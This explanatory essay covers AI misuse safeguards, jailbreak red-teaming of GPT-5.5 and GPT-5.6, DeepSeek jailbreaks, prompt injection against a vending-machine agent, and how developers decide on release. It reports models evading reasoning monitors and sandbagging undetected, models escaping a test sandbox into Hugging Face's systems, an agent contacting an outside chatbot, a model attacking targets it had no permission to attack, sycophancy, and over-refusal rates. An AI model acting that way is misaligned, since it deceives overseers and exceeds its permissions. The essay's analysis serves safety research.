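A developer can usually change a classifier faster than it can retrain the main model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and pass them to a slower model, which checks whether an answer breaks the company's policy and can block it. Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, also have activation classifiers, which examine the model's internal numbers as it writes. If the pattern suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text until a separate check determines whether to block it. Timm and colleagues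 consider such monitors harder to evade in many cases than text-only filters, which an attacker can often get past with a code or indirect phrasing.

On a test set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. It would probably catch a larger share of more obvious cases.

Some monitors also read the model's written reasoning, but this method may become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra controlled its reasoning better than Sol did and sometimes evaded the company's monitors on sabotage tasks when told to. A jailbreak could presumably include the same instruction.

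Blocking borderline requests as a safety margin, as the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 do, prevents some of these misses, because a dangerous request still gets blocked when an attacker makes it look a little more innocent. OpenAI was similarly conservative with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models.

### The cost to harmless users

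Most people who ask about viruses or software flaws mean no harm, so even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 80 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A wider safety margin, which blocks more borderline requests, raises the share of harmless requests blocked above 1%.

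The safeguards also affect people who repair security flaws for a living. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) records that outside cybersecurity advisers, whom the company consulted before the release, wanted the model to keep helping with many kinds of authorised vulnerability research, such as research on software that the researchers own. OpenAI lets users of GPT-5.6 retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. For Astra, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and might interrupt long tasks or work with no obvious connection to security.

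OpenAI's biology tests give some idea of the tradeoff. They measure the trained model alone, without classifiers.

| Share of test requests | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk requests handled safely | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 refused about three in ten harmless requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused about one in ninety. Over the same period, the share of severe-risk requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. This tradeoff could be sensible if the classifiers catch most of the extra unsafe answers, but it makes the system depend more on them.

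Developers can sometimes make a system handle harmful requests more safely while also refusing fewer harmless ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 on both measures in OpenAI's general safety tests. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

### Identity checks and monitoring

A user may lie about working for a security firm, as the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 did. An identity check settles whether the claim is true before the conversation starts. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, individuals verify who they are and organisations apply on behalf of their teams. Members get help with sensitive defensive work such as analysing malware. They must turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models, and OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. A similar programme covers biology.

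Such a programme lets a developer keep a wide safety margin for the public while exempting many of the people the margin inconveniences most. But a verified user can still be malicious or lose control of an account, and students and independent researchers may struggle to qualify.

Monitoring after release catches some of what the other safeguards miss. OpenAI may review, restrict or ban an account that reaches a set level of risk. It also makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

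Banning accounts that make suspicious requests works best against somebody who is still developing a jailbreak, because that usually takes many attempts. Somebody who copies a finished jailbreak from a forum may need only a few requests, and banning the account afterwards doesn't take back the answers.

### GPT-5.5: a repair that the finder couldn't check

OpenAI gave the UK institute a set of malicious cybersecurity requests to try on GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. In six hours of expert work, the institute developed a universal jailbreak that made the model produce forbidden material for every request, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured.

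OpenAI had also hired other outside testers, and it reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak they had found. This is some evidence that the defences had improved, but it doesn't replace the missing retest, because the institute had found a different attack and might have found a way round the repair. The system card gives no result for the institute's jailbreak on the launch version.

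The repair may well have worked, but readers have only OpenAI's account that it made changes, and the team best placed to test them had no chance to do so. Even after release, the institute could have resolved much of the doubt by testing a correctly configured copy for perhaps a few days.

### GPT-5.6: a new jailbreak in every round

OpenAI put far more work into testing GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 hours on A100-equivalent chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. With the safeguards on, the best attack from that search succeeded on 10.0% of CyberGym tasks at first and on none after further repairs.

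Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the system for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI gave them a close copy of the product. It also gave them information that real attackers would not have, namely the safety monitor's reasoning and live data on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all of their findings before launch.

The UK institute had similar access and also had the exact wording of the policies the monitor enforced. It tested the system over several rounds. OpenAI made repairs between rounds, but the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. Some of these let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. A jailbreak often took the testers only hours to develop, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks.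 By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's own reasoning makes these results look more serious. The company worries less about jailbreaks that work for only a single task, because serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and needing a new jailbreak for each one would soon become too much work for an attacker. The institute's jailbreaks didn't have to be replaced for each exchange. However, an outsider would lack the inside information and would risk a ban with each attempt. It is hard to say how much longer an outsider would need, and the card gives no estimate.

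### What one patched attack proves

The success rate of OpenAI's strongest automated attack fell from 10% to zero, which showed that the repaired system resisted that attack. But a class of attacks, such as those that give the model a false identity, contains a huge number of variants. Timm and colleagues estimate that their 67 building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

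They also expected public jailbreaks to work poorly if copied word for word, because developers patch the versions that circulate widely. So they generally rewrote public jailbreaks, keeping the underlying idea, and many of the new versions worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Patching the exact wording therefore does little against anyone who can rewrite a prompt. It is still worth doing because it stops people who copy and paste, who are probably the most numerous attackers.

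To learn whether a repair works against the whole class of attacks, a developer has to test it on attacks not used to make it. New variants generated at random are a start, but a skilled attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. Davies emphasises that attackers and defenders evolve together, with attacks growing more sophisticated as defences improve.

A developer with several testing teams could also compare their results to estimate how many jailbreaks they missed. If one team finds 12 jailbreaks, another finds 10, and six are on both lists, a method biologists use to count wild animals gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 different ones, so about four remain. If only one jailbreak were on both lists, the estimate would be 120, and patching the known ones would still leave most jailbreaks unfixed. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because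 both teams tend to find the jailbreaks that are easiest to find.

By these standards, the UK institute's results on GPT-5.6 are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI had not fixed the whole class of weaknesses, because the institute kept finding new examples after each repair.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and openly released weights

Some developers fail to block even the exact wording of a published jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It refused every dangerous request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that uses a fake developer test mode and had been published on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on 100% of requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, one of which relied on an invented user with special authority,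 each worked on 99.6%. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

DeepSeek may never have seen the social media post, but a regression test based on publicly known jailbreaks would have caught the problem before release.

Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could still add a classifier or ban accounts, as OpenAI does. It can do neither for copies of the model that people run on their own computers. It can publish an improved version, but nobody has to install it, and the company cannot delete or change existing copies. A jailbreak that works on the released weights will keep working as long as somebody keeps a copy.

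People who have the weights can also remove a model's refusals by training it further. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) described the guardrails of an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, as "illusory and easily removed". It reached the same conclusion about closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that customers could retrain through the companies' own services. Those companies could at least restrict or close the services.

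The developer of an open model therefore has to make its repairs before release. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on open models that work with proteins and found that it was effective, but that the effect might not last if somebody trains the model further. Such repairs matter more as open models improve. AISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier.

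### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Some security specialists think nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. Ordinary software can keep commands and data separate, so that a database doesn't run a customer's name as a command to delete records. A language model receives everything as one stream of text and has to infer which parts are instructions. Developers train models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a web page, but this training doesn't guarantee that a model will always follow the ranking. An agent also cannot ignore all instructions in documents, because users often ask it to follow them, as with a checklist or a recipe.

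The recent results are nonetheless impressive. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, resistance to instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so failures fell about eighteenfold. At the new rate, about 21 of every 10,000 such attacks would succeed. That may be tolerable if each success costs somebody a few dollars, but not if it empties a bank account. OpenAI also reports that, as it expanded its training against prompt injection, it kept finding new threats that could break existing models.

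Others reply that a developer can accept an agent that can be deceived, as long as the deceived agent can't do much harm. OpenAI's test of an office vending machine shows how this might work. Andon Labs had put an AI agent in charge of the machine's prices and orders. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It persuaded the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

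The attack could not push the price below $0.50, the minimum the system allowed. A better limit would have prevented most of the damage. The software around the agent could refuse any price below the item's cost, and accept a cancellation only from the account that placed the order. Neither rule would require the agent to recognise a trick. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the results in July 2026.

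Human confirmation is another such limit. OpenAI trains its models to request confirmation from the user before risky actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% on a test of this for financial transactions and 93% on a more general test. But if the model controls when to request confirmation, an injection that deceives it might also stop it from doing so. It seems safer for the surrounding software to require approval for every payment. Even then, a user who has to approve fifty actions a day may stop reading the requests.

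Limits on an agent also depend on the ordinary software that enforces them. In July 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. According to OpenAI, the combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

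Every permission a developer removes also makes the agent less useful. An assistant that can't send email can't leak files by email, but many people want an assistant mainly to deal with their email. A deployer can weigh this tradeoff well only if it knows how often the developer's tests deceived the agent.

### A minimum standard

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether a developer's safeguards are effective. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their comparison of four leading models, is an attempt to set a minimum requirement. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get a model to give usable help with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological,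 radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

The standard lets the developer choose its defences, but Timm and colleagues recommend several layers, so that the system still holds if one fails. They suggest independent filters on requests and answers, monitors for the model's reasoning and internal activity, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. A developer that starts late may need a long time to catch up. The strongest systems in the comparison took more than a year of work. Anthropic had begun deploying that work in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

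A model that withstands a fixed set of attacks may still be broken by experts within hours, while one that fails is open to people with much less skill. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's fixed attacks only days after OpenAI reported that the UK institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks. The institute's testers could adapt their attacks and had inside information.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. This would give developers a commercial reason to repair known weaknesses, though version 1.0 covers only chat and would be of little use to an agency buying an agent. The requirement could also tempt developers to block only the listed attacks. FAR.AI shares the unredacted report with developers, who need the details to make repairs but could also use them to train for the test. It plans to revise the attacks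 over time and held some back from the first version.

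## Deciding whether to release with a known weakness

Even after repairs, somebody can usually still trick the system, and the developer has to decide whether to release it anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding this when a model has dangerous capabilities. The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can change them. Anthropic changed its framework in February 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it would change its own.

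### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It doesn't cover an AI office assistant that testers can get to send a customer's files to a stranger, no matter how often they succeed.

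OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model with High capability makes an existing danger considerably worse, for example by giving a novice real help with a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, that could mean finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. A High model must have adequate safeguards against misuse before release, and a Critical model must have safeguards during development as well.

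Staff first measure what the model can do, using a version that almost never refuses, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after repair. The Safeguards Report should include any jailbreak that still works.

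The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews both reports. It can ask for more tests or recommend release, a narrower release, or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides and accepts any remaining risk. The group can't block that decision, but the board of directors can reverse it.

Under OpenAI's framework, the decision to release depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently". Staff have to choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, a minimum number of expert hours or an acceptable probability of disaster.

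A developer can still argue for releasing a model with a known jailbreak. OpenAI may argue that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that its monitors would stop them before they did too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. For each route to severe harm, one of these arguments can be enough. A universal jailbreak defeats the first argument, but OpenAI can still argue that it would ban the attacker in time. It probably used this argument to justify releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, after the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. This is a sensible way to think about layered defences, but the same results could have justified waiting.

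### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, relies instead on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and gives its reasons for continuing to develop and release them.

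GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic can say in a report that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high and still go ahead. So if Anthropic's safeguards fall short, the policy provides a stronger guarantee of an explanation than of a delay.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects most of the board, must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic rests its case partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's model adds to what other companies' models already create. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the Trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers.

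The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must judge it adequate before general release. Google DeepMind leaves about as much to judgement with "acceptable" as OpenAI does with "sufficiently".

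### Between release and cancellation

A developer that knows of a weakness in its system has several options short of cancelling the release. One is to delay, which makes sense if it has a repair to finish or a test to run. With GPT-5.5, a delay of perhaps a few days would have let the British institute check OpenAI's repair. But if nobody knows how to fix the weakness, waiting achieves little by itself.

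The developer can also release the system to a small group and widen access gradually. This helps it discover accidents and common annoyances, but it is likely to miss rare attackers. If one user in 100,000 would seriously misuse the system, a trial with 1,000 users has a 99% chance of including no such person. An attacker can also wait for the general release.

A developer can also reserve the dangerous capability for people whose identity and work it has checked, and give the public a more restricted version. Anthropic did roughly this in June 2026, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity.

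Removing a feature often works well against prompt injection. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 without ChatGPT's memory feature, because hidden instructions might have led the agent to reveal what it remembered about a user.

A developer can reverse all of these choices as long as it runs the model on its own computers, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI's framework partly reflects this difference, since releasing a model's weights, or letting customers retrain it, can require a new assessment even if the model hasn't changed.

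### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing, was not involved. But on 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it had told the White House to expect a delay.

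OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and so was much of the work on Astra, until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring, which required about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. On the same day, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

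Meanwhile, OpenAI staff found that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

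On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to receive that rating. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and the model came out two days later. The public version had restricted cyber abilities. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

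The process took 27 days from the first warning. OpenAI made real sacrifices, which it would have been unlikely to do if it regarded the framework as mere publicity. However, the framework gave outsiders very little to check the decision against. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but its examples of safeguards are for High models. Although OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model became Critical, it released Astra while the rewrite was still under way. It described what Critical safeguards must achieve in the same post in which it declared its safeguards good enough.

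Development did not halt completely either, since smaller training runs continued in August. Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the duty to halt began. OpenAI gave Astra the formal rating only once it believed the safeguards were ready, so on a literal reading it may never have had to halt. A rule like this would be stronger if it applied as soon as a company could no longer rule out the dangerous capability.

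OpenAI knew of weaknesses when it released Astra. In the cyber jailbreak tests, the model alone still did not refuse some harmful requests, so classifiers and account monitoring were needed to block them. The model's written reasoning had also become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to evade the monitors, could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

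OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it had seen this evasion when the model was instructed to evade, and because Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor. Good evidence for the second reason comes from tests in which OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets nearby that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 programming tasks. This evidence is weaker, because a model that can evade monitors might get fewer flags even if it misbehaves just as often.

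### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

OpenAI's frameworks and test scores were little help in an earlier case, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, praised bad ideas, and encouraged people in their anger or doubts, even though nobody had attacked it.

OpenAI described such a decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). An update to its model had done well in the standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery that could have confirmed their impression, and it gave more weight to the favourable results. It completed the launch on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

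The company then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned tests for flattery and an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback.

OpenAI had updated its Preparedness Framework ten days before the launch was complete, but the framework would not have prevented the mistake because flattery isn't among the capabilities it tracks. Formal measures can also miss a weakness to jailbreaks. An experienced red-teamer may sense that an attack is close to working, but if none has worked by the deadline, the recorded success rate is zero. A decision based only on recorded results would ignore the red-teamer's judgment, which may be the best warning available.

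### How much residual risk is acceptable

Many people would say that a developer shouldn't release a system until it has fixed every serious weakness found in testing. The people an attack would hurt have no say in the decision and receive little of the profit. A company with a launch date is also a poor judge of its own risks. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long the companies' safety efforts last and how robust they are will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment (*Axios' OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

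A strict rule would also be easier to enforce, because it is much easier for an outsider to check whether a particular attack still works than whether the overall risk is low.

Deciding when a finding is closed is difficult. If a developer only has to block the reported attack, a narrow patch satisfies the rule, and testers may find a similar attack within hours, as they did with GPT-5.6. If the developer must also block every similar attack, hardly any model would qualify for release.

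Delaying release can also do harm, because defenders use these models to find flaws before criminals do. Astra found two in a widely used browser engine during testing. Withholding such a model protects the public from some attacks but leaves it exposed to others that defenders could have used the model to prevent.

The opposing view is that a developer may release a system if the residual risk is low and the benefits outweigh it. People treat most technologies this way, but here the result is very sensitive to the estimated chance of disaster. Suppose a release has one chance in 10,000 of contributing to a disaster that costs $200 billion. The expected loss is $20 million, which the benefits of a popular model would probably exceed. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $2 billion. Developers can't use a jailbreak test to determine which estimate is right. A test may measure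 how often an attack gets an answer, but not how many people will try, how many could use the answer, or how many the police would stop.

The calculation also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A company's customers might gain $3 billion from a release while other people bear the whole $2 billion expected loss. It also assigns a dollar value to deaths, which many people would refuse to do.

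OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" test doesn't explicitly weigh the benefits of release against the risks. In practice, the benefits seem bound to influence the decision, because the chief executive who accepts the residual risk is also responsible for the company's products, and the Advisory Group tries to recommend measures that disrupt those products as little as possible.

The strict rule seems right for a fairly small set of findings, where the attack is repeatable, it gives real help towards mass harm, and no other safeguard would stop the attacker in time. It is also right for such a finding in a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't repair the copies later. A weakness could then count as "closed" once the people who found the attack have spent at least as long trying to get round the repair as they spent finding the attack, and have failed. For GPT-5.5, that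 would have meant six more hours of work on a correctly configured system. This wouldn't prove the system secure, but it would be little to ask compared with the months that developers spend on training.

For less serious findings, a developer can reasonably weigh the drawbacks of release against the benefits, as long as it records beforehand which risk it is accepting and why. For example, if it records that it expects to ban attackers before they can complete a long hacking task, others can later check that expectation against actual cases.

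### When rival models have the same flaw

Developers sometimes argue that a weakness matters less if competitors' models share it, since an attacker blocked by one company can go to another. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

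Rivals can also affect the decision less visibly. When the Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create, and the framework doesn't attach the same conditions to that step. But OpenAI compares a model's biological capabilities with the tools available in 2021, so competitors' progress can't make a new model look harmless when OpenAI rates those capabilities.

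The argument holds only if the rival model is a real substitute. The cheap jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 don't excuse a jailbreak of Astra unless Grok can also discover and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser.

Even when companies' models are equally capable, the argument that one more release adds little risk fails if every company uses it. Suppose five companies have equally capable models that share a flaw, and criminals carry out 100 attacks a year with whichever model still works. Each company can truthfully report that repairing only its own model would prevent none of the attacks, because the criminals would switch to another. If all five leave the flaw in place for that reason, the attacks continue, although repairing all five models would stop them. Each release can therefore add little risk on its own while all the companies contribute to a large total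 risk.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits this problem, but would still allow the company to lower its protections to slightly above the worst competitor's.

A shared flaw can also be worse than an isolated one. If a single technique works on every major model, a business can't protect itself by switching suppliers, and attackers need to learn only one technique.

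Anthropic makes a broader version of the argument. It warns in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose influence over the technology. Not everyone had understood Anthropic's earlier promises to depend on what competitors did. In an online discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quoted an older description of such commitments, under which developers would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd if that had meant only when others delayed too.

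The argument about competitors has some force against a long pause by one company, but much less against a delay to finish a repair. Astra came out less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown, and a delay of that length is unlikely to let a competitor take the lead. In the same month, according to Axios, Anthropic maintained that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Outsiders can examine that claim without considering what competitors do, because it concerns Anthropic's own safeguards.

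### Whether a decision at release comes too late

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that waiting until just before release to test a model is too late. It compares release testing to crash tests for cars, which work because a car mainly endangers people once customers drive it. But a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company, because thieves might steal its weights, employees might misuse it, or the model might pursue aims that nobody intended. METR considers tests before release necessary but insufficient. It also wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely, to monitor that use, and to publish how they decide whether to build more capable models.

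The objection seems weaker for jailbreaks, since the public can't jailbreak a model it can't reach. Prompt injection is different because OpenAI's staff use new models before release with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. An instruction hidden on a web page could therefore deceive such an agent before any customer had used it, and the agent might be able to do more damage inside the company than it could when used by a customer.

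The Hugging Face incident strongly supports METR's view, although nobody had tricked the models involved. The main one was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so a pre-release review would never have considered it. OpenAI later concluded from further tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, so it had evidently protected those products better than its own research environment.

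OpenAI has since moved some of its decisions earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "nobody can use this model to attack a power grid", and breaks it down into smaller claims with evidence for each. A reader can then see which claim a new jailbreak undermines and whether the rest of the argument still holds. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

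OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. Before each new stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Before staff can use the model for ordinary work, it must pass tests of its behaviour and have the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse as the public version. Before public release, OpenAI attacks the model again with automated tools and reviews the alerts raised while staff were using it.

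These reviews address much of METR's objection, since a weakness can now hold a model back well before launch. But OpenAI still judges how much evidence is enough. It has brought in four outside organisations, including METR, to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Outsiders who work inside the company can at least compare a safety case with the test results behind it.

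Developers also need a way to stop a model that has already passed a review. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

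## Which people in the company answer for the finding

Regulators and courts usually deal with a company as a whole, but individuals inside it decide whether to repair a weakness, delay a launch or warn anyone. When dozens of people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find one who will answer for it, even if nobody is trying to avoid responsibility.

Suppose a week before launch, a red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak that gets a new model to help with attacks on power stations. The team that trained the model points out that the classifiers should have caught the requests. The classifier team had built a more sensitive version, but the product managers rejected it because it blocked too many harmless requests. The product managers relied on a safety review that ended before anybody found the jailbreak. The head of safety can advise against the launch but can't stop it, and the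 chief executive has read a one-page summary showing a low attack success rate. Each of them can defend their own part fairly well, but the company still releases the model with the jailbreak working.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, reworks these barriers for machine learning and connects them to Bovens's idea of an actor who answers to a forum. Each barrier makes it harder for the forum to establish who should answer, and for what.

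The problem of many hands is that the people closest to a failure often didn't make the decision behind it. In the example, the classifier engineers are closest to the jailbreak, but the product managers chose the less sensitive classifier. In machine learning, different groups may also choose the data, train the model, compare versions and monitor the result, and other companies supply some components. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think that tracing a harm through these stages is a solvable technical problem.

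When many people know about a problem, it can also become less likely that any of them speaks up. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n employees know about the jailbreak, each values a delay at v, and raising the alarm would cost whoever does it c, perhaps in goodwill or a bonus. One alarm is enough. If everyone follows the same strategy, they settle where speaking and staying silent are equally attractive, which happens when the chance that all the others stay silent is c/v. Each person then stays silent with probability (c/v)^(1/(n−1)), so the chance that nobody speaks is

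(c/v)^(n/(n−1)).

If speaking up harms an employee a fifth as much as the delay benefits them, two employees would both stay silent 4% of the time, and ten would all stay silent 17% of the time. Real employees don't calculate like this, and some would speak up however much it harmed them. But this is still a reason to make one person responsible for a finding, in addition to copying more people into the email.

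Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard that nobody can help. Sinha and colleagues point out that many weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, so developers have a better excuse than programmers did in 1996. But an error that was once unavoidable can become negligent when better tools are available. FAR.AI's comparison in July 2026 probably made this true of some jailbreaks, because two developers' models withstood known techniques that worked on two other developers' models. Even if every model has some jailbreak, that doesn't explain why a company released a particular model with a particular jailbreak.

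People can also blame the computer. Nissenbaum likened this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues describe a subtler version. Engineers promise that a system will detect tumours with 94% accuracy, and when it misses one, they can reply that it is performing as expected. This treats the 6% error rate as unavoidable, when people chose to accept it. After a successful attack, a developer could use a published attack success rate in the same way. Somebody decided that the rate was low enough, and that person should be able to explain why.

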